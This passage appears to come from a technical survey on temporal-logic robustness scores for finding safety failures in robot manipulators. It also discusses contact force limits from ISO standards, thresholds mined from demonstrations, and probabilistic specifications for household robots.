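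*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) uses the additive formula, which combines the scores of satisfied clauses by taking the reciprocal of the sum of their reciprocals. In meters, radians and newtons, the knife run scores 0.041, but the force clause contributes only about 1% of that sum, so the additive score still needs normalization. The score also depends on how the rule is written, because repeating a satisfied clause halves that clause's score. Large margins early in a run can also hide a later near miss.

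The experiments compared this formula with the standard one and with a baseline that used only the true-or-false verdict. Each search could use up to 1000 simulations. These are some of the results, as successes out of 20.

| Rule | Standard | Additive | True or false only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five gear requirements at set times | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Engine-speed limit of 3500 rpm that applies only in fourth gear and a narrow throttle range | 0 | 19 | 0 |
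| At least 1 second in each gear after a shift | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Bounds on three internal signals of an analog-to-digital converter | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial system designed to mislead both scores | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The additive score did best on rules with many conditions, but no method was best in every case. On several ordinary rules, the true-or-false baseline did as well as one or both of the numerical scores. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues recommend including this baseline in future comparisons, which seems wise for household robots too.

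Averaging only over time addresses a different weakness, that an "always" score depends on a single moment. But a plain average can be positive despite a violation. Distance margins of 0.50, 0.25, −0.02 and 0.32 m average 0.26 m, although the third is a violation. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) added averaged versions of "until" and "eventually" to STL for falsification. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, that method has separate positive and negative scores and keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum for "and" and "or". It therefore doesn't solve the problem of combining clauses with different scales.

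### Scoring the trigger and the response separately

When a rule has a trigger, a search can avoid comparing some of the units. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for encounters in which a trained ship controller breaks traffic rules at sea, then add those encounters to its training. They score a rule's trigger and response separately. If the trigger never occurs, the search minimizes how far the run was from triggering the rule, plus a large constant M. If the trigger occurs, the search minimizes the margin of the response.

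Suppose the tilt limit applies only when the person is within 1 m, and M is 1000. A run in which the person never comes closer than 1.4 m scores 1000.4. A run in which the person comes to 0.9 m and the tilt margin is 12° scores 12. The search therefore first brings the person closer and then reduces the tilt margin, without comparing meters with degrees. The score is still negative exactly when the robot violates the response after a trigger. M only has to be larger than any possible response margin, so that a vacuous pass, in which the trigger never occurs, can't be mistaken for a near miss.

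If two clauses must share a score, a designer could convert their margins to times, for example by dividing a distance by the maximum speed. If the knife can move at 0.5 m/s and turn at 90° per second, its margins of 0.08 m and 5° become 0.16 and 0.06 seconds. These times are roughly how soon the robot could break each clause. Force is harder to convert because it can rise by hundreds of newtons within a millisecond in a collision with a rigid surface.

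Recent work has not settled on one solution. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues (September 2026) still use the standard minimum and maximum, and say smoother formulas might also help. Their language model receives both the score and the values of the output signals at the moment that decided it, so it could detect a small force margin that the minimum leaves out. But the minimum also selects that moment, so a change of units could change which values the model receives.

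### What tests on cars and engines leave open

Most of these experiments use models of cars and engines, and none of the scoring comparisons above includes a robot touching an object. The car models have some abrupt changes, such as gear shifts. But their speeds and engine rates vary throughout a run, whereas a contact force can stay at zero for most of a run and then jump.

The bandit could have trouble with a collision-force clause. If the limit is 40 N, the margin is 40 N in every run before any contact, so the clause's reward is (40 − 40)/40 = 0. The bandit would try the clause only because of the term for neglected clauses, and the optimizer would then have no change in margin to guide its search. A score that uses distance before contact and force afterwards might solve this, but it would need testing. Contact also complicates range normalization, because the highest force in a simulated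 impact depends on the solver's time step. It is also unknown how often manipulation rules include a clause that the robot cannot break, which is the problem that made Breach fail in the speed and rpm test.

### Which violation is worse

Dividing each signal by its operating range helps a search, but the resulting scores don't show which harm is more serious. A blade 0.20 m from the person and a grip of 43.5 N both score −0.05, although the blade could injure the person and the grip may only mark the handle. Mehdipour and colleagues call a run "more severe" when its signals exceed their limits by more or for longer. This is a reasonable measure for one signal, but it does not compare injury to a person with damage to an object.

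Weighting clauses by seriousness in the search score can draw the search away from the most serious clause. Suppose a designer considers the distance clause ten times as important as the others and multiplies its margin by 10. A violation of −0.05 becomes −0.5, as intended. In the example run, however, the distance margin rises from 0.040 to 0.40, far above the other two, so the search is less likely to focus on the clause that matters most. Multiplying the car's speed by 10 had the same effect on Breach. Dividing the distance margin by 10 would draw the search towards the person but also make a dangerous violation look trivial.

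It therefore seems better to search for violations first and rank them afterwards. During the search, each clause can keep its own unit, and either a bandit algorithm can divide the simulations between clauses or each clause can have its own search. An engineer can then weight the violations to rank them by seriousness. The weights, like the limits themselves, have to come from evidence about injury and damage or from somebody's judgment.

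## Searches for failures in simulated robot arms

Tests on car models don't cover failures such as an object slipping out of a gripper. A few studies have run robustness-guided searches, or closely related optimizations, on simulated robot arms, where grasping and sliding affect the score. How relevant their results are to safety depends on what the formulas required and whether the score made the search more effective than guessing.

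### Eight tasks in Isaac Sim

*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a public benchmark of eight tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm. The tasks are reaching a point, stacking cubes, putting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a ball, pushing a ball towards a hole, opening a door and laying a cloth on a table. The controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, receive the states of the arm and the object directly instead of camera images, so the tests can't reveal perception errors.

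The falsification framework uses the usual loop of a system model, an STL monitor and an optimizer. The optimizer varies the initial position of the object or the target.

They compared three optimizers, running 30 searches on each controller with at most 300 simulations per search. Random search chooses trial points without using the scores. Nelder-Mead moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower scores. Dual annealing also looks for lower scores but sometimes accepts a higher one, which lets it escape a local minimum.

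Dual annealing did best overall. Random search beat it by one success in ball pushing and in peg insertion with one type of controller, but dual annealing had a noticeable advantage in the other tasks. Nelder-Mead did poorly, probably because it got stuck in local minima. Random search does not use the temporal-logic score, so dual annealing's advantage over it is fairly direct evidence that such a score can help find robot arm failures, provided the optimizer can escape local minima.

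The formula also provided a check on the training reward. Zhou and colleagues found that controllers with high rewards did not reliably complete their tasks, and that the search could still find failures in well-trained controllers.

However, the monitor checks only whether the arm completed the task, so a robot that pulls the door hard enough to bend the hinge would still pass. The physical Panda has a torque sensor in every joint, so a limit on effort would have been a natural addition.

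### Mapping where a controller fails

A search that stops at the first counterexample doesn't show how large the surrounding problem is. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, wanted a map of the robustness score over all the scenes a robot might meet, including those where it only just succeeds. They tested three tasks:

| Task | Formula (distances in meters, times in seconds) | What they varied |
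| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a cube | F[0,1] (gripper to cube ≤ 0.05) | Position of the cube |
| Move a cube to another container | (grasp → gripper to cube ≤ 0.1) U[0,30] (cube to goal ≤ 0.05) | Mass of the cube, 20 to 70 g |
| Knock a puck to a target | F[0,2] G[0,2] (puck to goal ≤ 0.1) | Position of the target |

Their method fits a statistical model to the scores so far to predict the score of any untested scene and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It then simulates a scene where it expects the prediction to be poor or uncertain, and updates the model. They compared this with using random scenes and evenly spaced ones, measuring how accurately each resulting model predicted the score at 1,000 test points.

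In the reaching task, the adaptive method beat both alternatives at most simulation counts. With 50 simulations, it found that the arm fails near the edges of the table and in a zone close to its base, where the arm can't reach the cube without hitting itself or exceeding a joint limit. In the puck task, the adaptive method did worse than even spacing until it had run 50 to 60 simulations, and better after that.

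It had no clear advantage over even spacing in the cube-moving task. The score was flat for cubes between 20 and 35 g, which the robot moved easily, and flat again at 60 g and above, where the robot couldn't lift them. Between 35 and 60 g, the score jumped repeatedly because the cube slipped out at different stages of the motion.

Earlier sections traced plateaus to true-or-false contact flags. Most of the formula here consists of distances, which change gradually during a run, but the score still jumps from one scene to the next because a gram of extra mass can determine whether the cube falls. Replacing contact flags with distances therefore won't always give an optimizer a score that varies smoothly between scenes.

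The cube formula may also be weaker than its English version, "If you grasp the cube, don't drop it until you reach the target," depending on how the predicate "grasp" is defined. If "grasp" becomes false when the cube leaves the fingers, the implication is true from that moment on. A drop then violates the formula only if the cube fails to reach the goal within 30 seconds, so a robot that tossed the cube into place would pass. If "grasp" instead stays true after the first grasp, the toss violates the formula as soon as the cube is more than 0.1 m from the gripper.

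In the puck task, Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a publicly available trained controller after lowering the table's sliding friction from 0.1 to 0.06. As they expected, the robot knocked the puck off the table when the target was on the far side. Unexpectedly, it also failed when the target was nearly in line with the puck in one direction but far away in the other, because it overshot and couldn't get behind the puck quickly enough to correct the error. A tester who checked only a few typical positions could easily miss this failure.

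The paper's introduction gives "Never drop fragile objects on the floor" as one example of a specification, but none of the three experiments tests a rule of that kind. In the cube task, a tighter grip would raise the score, and the formula would not penalize a grip that crushed the cube.

### Using the score to improve a motion

Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, used robustness in the opposite direction, to find motions that satisfy a formula. A simulated Panda arm had to visit three rectangular regions on schedule:

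F[3,4] A ∧ F[8,10] B ∧ F[13,15] C

The optimizer chose nine numbers: the duration and the x and y endpoint of each of three movements. This is an easy case for a temporal-logic score, because the optimizer sets positions and times, the same kinds of quantities the formula checks. Even so, the results varied a lot between versions of robustness. The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied the whole formula.

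| Version of robustness | Bayesian optimization | Evolution strategy (CMA-ES) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard minimum and maximum | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Log-sum-exponential | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Smooth | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Space and time average | 9.9% | 0% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| "New" | 27.4% | 6.7% |

"New" robustness is a weighted average that keeps the sign of the standard score and gives the smallest margin the most weight. The second column can't be used for a ranking because each experiment had only 60 runs, so 6.7% is four successes and 1.7% is one. Each run took about 25 minutes, which explains why there were so few. At that speed, a search of 300 simulations, the limit in the Isaac Sim tests, would take more than five days.

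Dhonthi and colleagues also report that normalization is difficult in practice because the complicated boundaries of an arm's workspace make it hard to determine the right range for each signal.

The same researchers then applied the method to skills that a person teaches by moving the arm by hand. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints*, a program learns a model of the demonstrated motion, and Bayesian optimization adjusts the model to meet a new requirement. One example keeps two of the original regions, forbids a third for five seconds and adds a fourth:

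F L₁ ∧ G[12,17] ¬L₂ ∧ F L₃ ∧ F[8,12] L₄

This spares the person from demonstrating the whole skill again. The researchers chose "New" robustness because of its results in the 2021 study. The smooth version did slightly better with Bayesian optimization in that study, but its scaling factor needs tuning for each problem.

Another example in the paper shows how easily a formula can differ from its description. The English requirement is to stay inside a region from 12 to 15 seconds, but the formula uses G[12,17], so an optimizer would enforce the requirement for two extra seconds.

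The method accepts contact forces as signals, but these formulas constrain only the position of the robot's hand. The researchers assume the best solution is safe if its parameters stay within bounds derived from the variation among the demonstrations. That assumption may be reasonable for small adjustments in a factory cell, but it would not be enough in a kitchen, where a person may be standing somewhere that was empty during the demonstrations.

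### Searches on vision-language-action models

Searches for failures of VLAs have become common, but there seems to be no published one that minimizes a temporal-logic score on a manipulation task. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested four VLAs on picking up one of seven objects, such as a can, a carrot or a sponge. A run passes if the robot grasps and lifts the object. The search has to work from that pass or fail, and one of its two versions does so as follows:

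1. Generate a set of candidate scenes, partly near earlier failures.
2. Use a classifier trained on the earlier runs to estimate each candidate's probability of failure, p.
3. Measure how different each candidate is from the scenes already tested, as a number d between 0 and 1.
4. Run the candidate with the highest value of αp + (1 − α)d, then retrain the classifier.

The weight α grows during the search to a maximum of 0.85, so the program explores at first and concentrates on likely failures later. For example, a candidate with p = 0.3 and d = 0.9 beats one with p = 0.8 and d = 0.1 by 0.78 to 0.24 when α is 0.2, but loses to it by about 0.70 to 0.39 when α is 0.85.

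The success rate of the VLA GR00T-N1.6 fell from 64.4% to 34.7% on scenes chosen in this way. The classifier turned pass-or-fail labels into a graded estimate, which can guide a search without a margin from a formula. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* gets a graded estimate by averaging repeated runs, and rewards a new scene if the policy fails in it more often than in earlier scenes where it behaved similarly.

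Both approaches depend on failures being fairly common. Kanwal and colleagues can't train their classifier until they have seen at least one failure, which takes only a few runs when a policy fails a third of the time. If a policy brings a knife too close to a person once in 500 runs, they may have to run hundreds of scenes before they can start training. A distance margin would inform the search from the first run. The case for using robustness is therefore stronger for rare safety violations than for failures to pick up a carrot.

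The usual success test would be easy to write as a formula. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), which predicts VLA failures in the same simulator, requires the robot to grasp the object and lift it by at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. The lifting requirement can be written as F G[0,4] (lift ≥ 2 cm), with time counted in frames. A run that holds the object at 1.9 cm scores −0.1 cm, and one that holds it at 0.5 cm scores −1.5 cm. But every run in which the object stays on the table scores −2 cm, whether the gripper missed it by 1 cm or 20 cm, so a search would also need to use the gripper's distance from the object.

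Other tools score VLAs against safety rules. Mensah and Kress-Gazit connect their STL monitor to nine simulation environments. Their drawer-closing example keeps the 140 N contact limit and also limits commanded torque to 12 N·m at the wrist joints and 80 N·m at any joint. The monitor returns a score at every step. An optimizer could try to lower this score by changing the scene, but they use the monitor only to evaluate rollouts. The safety benchmarks *SafeManip* and SafeVLA-Bench also only evaluate rollouts.

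In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to accept an STL requirement alongside its written instruction, using pairs of runs in which one satisfied the requirement and the other violated it. The share of runs satisfying the requirement rose by between 24.8 and 40.7 percentage points, while task success fell by at most 1.8 points. The experiments used a simulated quadcopter, so they tested avoiding objects but not handling them.

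### Language models as falsifiers

The language-model search by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues in September 2026 has also not been tested on robot arms. Its running example is the car with the speed limit of 120, and none of its benchmarks is a manipulation task. The search improved when the prompt included the signal values at the moment that determined the score.

Some robot arm failures are easy to guess. A language model would probably try a heavier cube or a more slippery table early on, and both would have exposed failures in Innes and Ramamoorthy's tasks. The hole in their puck map is harder to guess because it depends on how one trained controller behaves, so the model would have to rely on the scores to find it, like any other optimizer.

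### What these formulas say about safety

The car rule sets a limit that the system must never exceed, as safety rules usually do. Most of the arm formulas describe goals, requiring the hand or an object to be in a certain region at a certain time. The main exception is the forbidden region in the taught skill. "Grasp" is the only contact predicate in the formulas quoted from the searches and optimizations on arms. None of these formulas limits a force, refers to a person or sets different requirements for a knife and a sponge.

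A counterexample to such a formula shows that the robot failed at its job, and a search that finds none gives some evidence of competence, but neither result is evidence about safety. Under the rule F(knife in drawer), a run gets the same score whether the blade passes 1 m or 5 cm from a person. The search will also be concentrated on the wrong scenes for testing safety, such as those with the drawer at the edge of the arm's reach, because the knife is least likely to end up in the drawer in those scenes.

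Deadlines can cause a cautious robot to fail its specification. If a robot stops because a child has walked up to it and the knife reaches the drawer late, the robot violates a formula like F[0,10](knife in drawer). An engineer who retrained the policy on such counterexamples could teach it not to stop. A household specification should therefore allow a delay while somebody is in the way, or engineers should at least report safety and completion separately.

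Whether safety formulas would improve these searches is still an open question, but it looks feasible to test with current tools. Researchers could run three searches on one policy, with the same scenes and number of simulations, each guided by a different score: pass or fail on the task, robustness of the goal, or robustness of rules on distance and force. They could then use the same separate monitor to count the distinct safety violations that each search finds.

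## Where threshold numbers come from

A search guided by distance and force needs a number for each limit, and changing that number can change which runs violate the rule. For example, most of the stove runs that violated Mensah and Kress-Gazit's first contact rule satisfied their looser one. Designers get these numbers by measuring what hurts people or breaks objects, by choosing a plausible value, or by fitting a value to recorded runs.

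### Measured limits on contact with people

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a blunt probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the values recorded there. Read literally, this means about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit, although pain from blunt pressure normally begins well before injury.

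These are some of the limits for sustained contact, in which the robot presses on or clamps a body part:

| Body area | Force | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Hand (palm) | 140 N | 260 N/cm² |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² |

Both limits double for a brief impact after which the body part can move away, except on the skull, forehead and face. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's looser stove rule also doubles its limit for spikes, although it was for a robot pressing a button rather than touching a person.

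A formula that uses the table needs one clause per body area, such as G(touches face → f ≤ 65), so the monitor must identify which part of the body the robot is touching. Checking the pressure limits also requires the contact area. A force of 140 N on the palm stays within 260 N/cm² only if it is spread over at least 0.54 cm², and a simulator that treats contact as a set of points does not provide this area.

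In 2025 ISO included these contact limits in a full standard, the revised ISO 10218-2 for industrial robot applications. The limits still describe blunt contact with adults at work. The volunteers included no children, and the table doesn't cover wineglasses, laptops or blades. If a knife edge 0.05 mm wide touches 3 cm of the palm, the contact area is 0.015 cm², and the pressure limit corresponds to a force of about 4 N. That force is a poor guide to whether the knife will cut, which depends on how sharp the edge is and whether it slides.

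ISO 13482, on personal care robots, is the standard closest to a household robot. Its 2014 edition has no comparable table of force limits and leaves manufacturers to set limits through their own risk assessments. Its introduction acknowledges that complete, internationally recognized data on pain and injury are lacking. The edition also notes that later editions may add numerical data for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

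For the knife, a more useful part of ISO/TS 15066 is its method for calculating how far a moving robot must stay from a person to stop before they touch. It mainly adds the distance the person covers before the robot stops, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and its braking distance. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes for another 0.2 seconds. The person covers 0.48 m in that time and the arm about 0.05 m, for a total of 0.53 m before any allowance for sensor error. The 0.30 m in the knife rule is therefore too small for someone walking towards the robot. Even 0.53 m only ensures that the blade has stopped moving by the time the person reaches it.

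### Limits that designers choose

Peng and colleagues set the constants in their household benchmark by hand. An object counts as upright if it tilts by no more than 45° in the clutter and cabinet tasks, 30° in the stacking and jar tasks, and 15° if it is a container carrying liquid. A spill is a loss of more than 15% of the liquid's particles. An object counts as dropped if it comes within 5 cm of the floor, so a cup that slips from the gripper onto the table doesn't count. The paper calls the 15° limit "tight" but gives no other reason for any of these values.

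Some thresholds could be derived from geometry. A cylindrical glass starts to spill when the tangent of its tilt angle equals the gap between liquid and rim divided by the glass's radius. A glass with a radius of 3.5 cm spills at about 16° when filled to 1 cm below the rim, and at about 41° when filled to 3 cm below it. The 15° limit suits the fuller glass but is much too strict for the other.

A free-standing object tips over once its center of mass passes the edge of its base. A wineglass with a base radius of 3.5 cm and a center of mass 11 cm above the base reaches that point at a tilt of about 18°. The 45° limit therefore detects this glass's fall only after it has begun.

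The spill limit allows a 300 ml cup to lose 45 ml, which is trivial over a sink but could ruin a laptop. A limit on how much liquid reaches each object, as in the damage model of Balaji and colleagues, would distinguish the two cases.

The benchmark's results can't show whether the clutter limits are right. No run violated its specification in 5,775 clutter rollouts across seven policies, so looser limits would have given the same verdicts. The verdicts also don't distinguish a cup that tilted by 2° from one that tilted by 14°. If the monitor recorded the largest tilt in each run, researchers could try other limits afterwards, much as *SafeManip* sweeps its own thresholds.

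### Fitting a limit to recorded runs

Researchers can also start from a formula with unknown numbers and find them from recorded runs, which is called mining. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) does this with parametric STL, in which a letter can replace any threshold or time bound. For example, G(f ≤ p) requires the grip force f never to exceed p, and replacing p with a number gives an ordinary STL formula. The set of parameter values for which a trace satisfies the formula is called the validity domain.

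Many useful formulas are monotone in each parameter, which means that changing the parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. For example, a trace that satisfies G(f ≤ 30) also satisfies G(f ≤ 31). A single boundary separates the parameter values that violate the formula from those that satisfy it, and a program can find that boundary by bisection. If the peak grip forces in four demonstrations are 18, 22, 27 and 31 N, a search that starts with a range of 0 to 80 N converges to 31 N, the lowest limit that all four demonstrations satisfy.

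1. At 40 N, all four demonstrations satisfy the rule, so the boundary is at 40 N or lower.
2. At 20 N, three of them violate it, so the boundary is above 20 N.
3. At 30 N, one violates it, so the boundary is above 30 N.
4. At 35 N, all four satisfy it, so the boundary is between 30 and 35 N.

Seven tests narrow the range to between 30.6 and 31.25 N, and further tests converge on 31 N. The program could have taken the highest force here, but bisection also works for nested formulas, where no single reading determines the threshold.

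In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) look for the tightest value that the traces satisfy, meaning one that would fail after a small change. A looser value can be true but useless, such as a limit of 200 mph for a car whose top speed is 100. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is monotone, but a standard solver did so for four sample formulas in about a tenth of a second each.

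The tightest limit depends entirely on the most extreme demonstration. If a fifth person grabs the cup roughly, at 55 N, the limit rises from 31 to 55 N. Without that demonstration, the limit is probably too strict. The 31 N demonstration satisfies it with zero robustness, and if later demonstrations resemble the first four, the next one has a one in five chance of exceeding their maximum. Asarin and colleagues note that it may be safer to choose a value deep inside the validity domain, although this conflicts with finding the tightest one.

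Some rules are not monotone. For example, a rule might require the grip force to stay between p and p + 10 N, because a weak grip drops the cup and a strong one cracks it. Raising p makes the upper limit easier to satisfy and the lower limit harder. Asarin and colleagues note that their boundary search does not apply to formulas of this kind. A designer can often avoid the problem by giving each limit its own parameter.

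### Two unknowns give a curve

Suppose the rule should allow a brief squeeze when the fingers close and then require a gentler grip. The formula F[0,s] G(f ≤ p) requires the force f to fall to p or below within s seconds and stay there, where s and p are unknown. In one demonstration, the force peaks at 31 N after 0.2 seconds and then declines steadily. Each row below gives the lowest force limit p that this demonstration satisfies for a given settling time s.

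| Settling time s | Lowest force limit p |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 31 N |
| 0.5 s | 24 N |
| 1 s | 20 N |
| 2 s | 16 N |

All four pairs are as tight as possible, and none makes the others redundant. For example, a grip that holds steady at 22 N satisfies the second pair but violates the third. A grip that stays at 28 N for 0.8 seconds and then drops to 18 N violates the second pair but satisfies the third.

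Jin and colleagues' program tightens one parameter at a time and returns a single pair, so the result depends on which parameter it tightens first. If it starts from the loose values of 2 seconds and 40 N and tightens the force first, it returns 16 N after 2 seconds. If it tightens the time first, it returns 31 N from the start. The user chooses the order, and so decides whether a strong grip or a slow release matters more. For a cup, the designer could avoid this choice by requiring several pairs at once.

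Calculating the whole boundary exactly is slow. For a formula with three unknowns, Asarin and colleagues' exact method took 84 seconds on a trace of 16 samples and did not finish within the ten-minute limit on 32. Their approximate method, which tests selected points and narrows the gap between satisfied and violated ones, handled 1,024 samples, but its computing time still grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL* describes a later algorithm that works through the formula piece by piece, much as a monitor does, instead of searching the space of values.

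### Mining from robot demonstrations

In *Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Information*, Xu, Belta and Julius (2015) fitted formulas to movements of a PHANToM Omni, a small arm that a person moves by hand. They recorded ten desired movements, in which they lifted the folded arm, and ten undesired ones, in which they extended the arm while lifting it. One of the two best position formulas separates the groups using a threshold of about 255 mm on the height of the arm's tip between 1.56 and 4 seconds.

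Their program penalizes every movement that is not on the correct side of the limit by at least a chosen margin ε. In the grip example, suppose somebody labels two more demonstrations, at 55 and 60 N, as too rough, and ε is 5 N. Every limit from 36 to 50 N then has zero penalty, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them. With only good examples, Xu and colleagues use a different penalty that discourages both small and very large margins, so that the formula is neither too specific nor too general.

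Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, have the user supply the formulas, including the numbers, instead of mining limits. The program uses the formulas to rank good and bad demonstrations and to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. If a demonstration breaks a hard requirement, such as a range of joint speeds, the states where it does so get a negative reward. During training, an attempt ends as soon as the learner breaks a hard requirement. They ask the user partly because a demonstration can't show a safety condition explicitly. In a follow-up with simulated robot arms, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), they add that the quality of the demonstrations typically limits the quality of the rewards and policies learned from them.

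*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model watch a video of a task and write parametric formulas, but doesn't let it choose any numbers. A program then fits the thresholds and time bounds to 70% of a set of successful robot runs and uses the other 30% to remove formulas that successful behavior doesn't support. For pushing a cube, the model wrote seven formulas, including one that requires the cube always to stay on its support. Across four manipulation tasks, policies trained with rewards from such formulas completed the task at some point in 85.8% of runs on average, compared with 81.5% for policies trained with the tasks' own hand-written rewards.

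This is good evidence that mined numbers are useful for teaching a task, but the filter could make safety worse. If successful robots routinely swing a blade past people, a rule against this would get a very loose threshold or disappear. In an example from *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), two demonstrations reach a lamp, but only one satisfies the formulas about staying away from a wall. The manipulation vocabulary that Atasever and colleagues give the model also has no predicate for force and no role for a person.

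The template limits what mining can find. Fitting p in G(f ≤ p), for example, cannot reveal that the direction of the blade matters. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed structure prevents mining from deriving new knowledge, so their program builds formulas from table-setting videos, starting with simple relations between objects. It leaves the spatial and temporal values open, and a planning program fills in the times later.

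### What people did and what is safe

The main objection to mined limits is that they describe what the demonstrators did, which may be more or less than what is safe. If four people grip a mug with at most 31 N, the mined limit is 31 N, but they haven't shown that 32 N would crack the mug. If they had gripped eggs with the same force, the mined limit would still be 31 N even if several eggs had broken.

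Jin and colleagues' full procedure fits the tightest limit to the traces, searches for a run that breaks it, adds that run to the traces and fits the limit again, repeating until the search finds no more violations. An ordinary failure search would treat a grip of 52 N that broke the limit as a failure by the robot, but this procedure raises the limit to 52 N. If the gripper can exert up to 70 N and the search is thorough, the final limit will be close to 70 N.

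That result suits the procedure's original purpose, which was to help engineers find out what an existing controller does. Jin and colleagues also used it to find a bug in a prototype diesel engine controller, and a designer confirmed the bug. For a household policy, an engineer should treat the mined number as a measurement of the robot's behavior and compare it with a limit from another source.

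Mining thresholds from demonstrations can also be circular. Peng and colleagues kept only the training demonstrations that passed their monitor. A tilt limit fitted to their 1,040 jar demonstrations would be at most 30°, because the monitor had already rejected any demonstration that tilted further.

One reply to the objection is to add negative examples, as Xu and colleagues did. These lower the top of the range, but only to the mildest bad example, and the labels have to mark harm. In their experiment, extending the arm was labeled undesired although it wasn't dangerous. For objects, researchers can easily produce harmful examples by squeezing cups until they crack, but they are then measuring the threshold rather than mining it from data. They can't have a robot cut people to collect examples, so those would have to come from simulation or accident reports.

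Expert review is the other common response. A mining program can show the reviewer which demonstration determined each limit. The reviewer can then watch the 55 N run, decide whether the person was careless or the cup was heavy, and remove the run if necessary. Xu and colleagues also include an expert's opinion in the calculation, by adding a weighted penalty for the distance between the mined region and one the expert defined in advance. They tried weights of 1 and 100, the larger meant to keep the result closer to the expert's region. A large weight amounts to setting the limit by hand, so the expert then needs a reason for the number.

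For simple limits, people can sometimes choose the number after the search has run. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos infer the ranges of parameters for which a property does not hold on a system in *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems*. A single simulated run that reaches 52 N shows that the robot can violate every force limit below 52 N, so the search can look for the highest force and people can choose the limit afterwards. This doesn't work as well for constants that determine when a rule applies, such as the distance at which the robot has to start pointing the blade away, because changing them changes which runs the search should look for.

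Numbers measured in tests and numbers mined from demonstrations seem most useful together, as two ends of a range. Suppose the weakest cups in a test crack at 60 N and careful demonstrators grip them at up to 31 N. A limit below 31 N would classify some ordinary handling as unsafe, and one close to 60 N would leave no margin for a weaker cup. If the demonstrators had gripped harder than 60 N, either the demonstrations or the test cups would be unrepresentative.

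The upper and lower bounds are harder to find for the knife. Researchers could record how close people come to each other while carrying knives in a kitchen, but people can pass safely at 20 cm because they have noticed each other. A robot that copied that distance without the same awareness would be more dangerous than the people it learned from.

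## Probability and risk in specifications for unpredictable homes

Even a well-supported limit may be impossible to keep in every run. A robot might keep a knife 0.35 m from a person in one run and 0.25 m in the next because the person turned around, the handle slipped in the gripper or a camera's distance estimate was wrong. If errors in the estimated distance follow a normal distribution, there is always some chance, however small, that the true distance is below the 0.30 m limit. A rule that every possible run has to satisfy would then reject every policy, whether it fails once in a million runs or every other run.

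A designer can instead limit how likely a violation is, how unsure the robot is about each predicate, or how bad the worst runs are.

### Limits on the chance of a violation

The simplest replacement for "always" is a chance constraint, which requires a run to satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, one run in a hundred may violate the formula. A robot that carries a knife three times a day could then come too close to somebody about once a month, so δ should depend on how often the robot does the task as well as on the possible harm.

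A limit on the probability of a violation at each step is much weaker than the same limit over a whole run. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance that the blade is too close. The share of runs with at least one violation is 87% if violations at different steps are independent, but only 1% if they all occur in the same runs.

### Predicates that the robot is unsure about

Sadigh and Kapoor (2016), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, put the probability inside the predicate. In their logic, PrSTL, a predicate is true at time t if

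P(λ(x(t), α) < 0) > 1 − ε

Here x is the signal, α is a quantity the robot is unsure about, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 0.5. In the knife example, α is the person's position and λ is 0.30 minus the distance. "And", "or", "always" and "until" work on these predicates as in ordinary STL.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the error in the estimated distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The predicate is true only if the estimate exceeds 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.38 m. If a better view reduces the standard deviation to 2 cm, an estimate of about 0.33 m is enough. The rule therefore adapts as the robot gathers data, which Sadigh and Kapoor consider one of the logic's distinguishing features.

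Negation works differently in PrSTL than in ordinary STL. At an estimated 0.35 m with the 5 cm error, the robot assigns an 84% probability to the blade being far enough away and 16% to it being too close. Neither probability reaches 95%, so both "far enough" and its negation are false. A PrSTL monitor should therefore never infer that a situation is safe just because the robot can't establish that it is unsafe.

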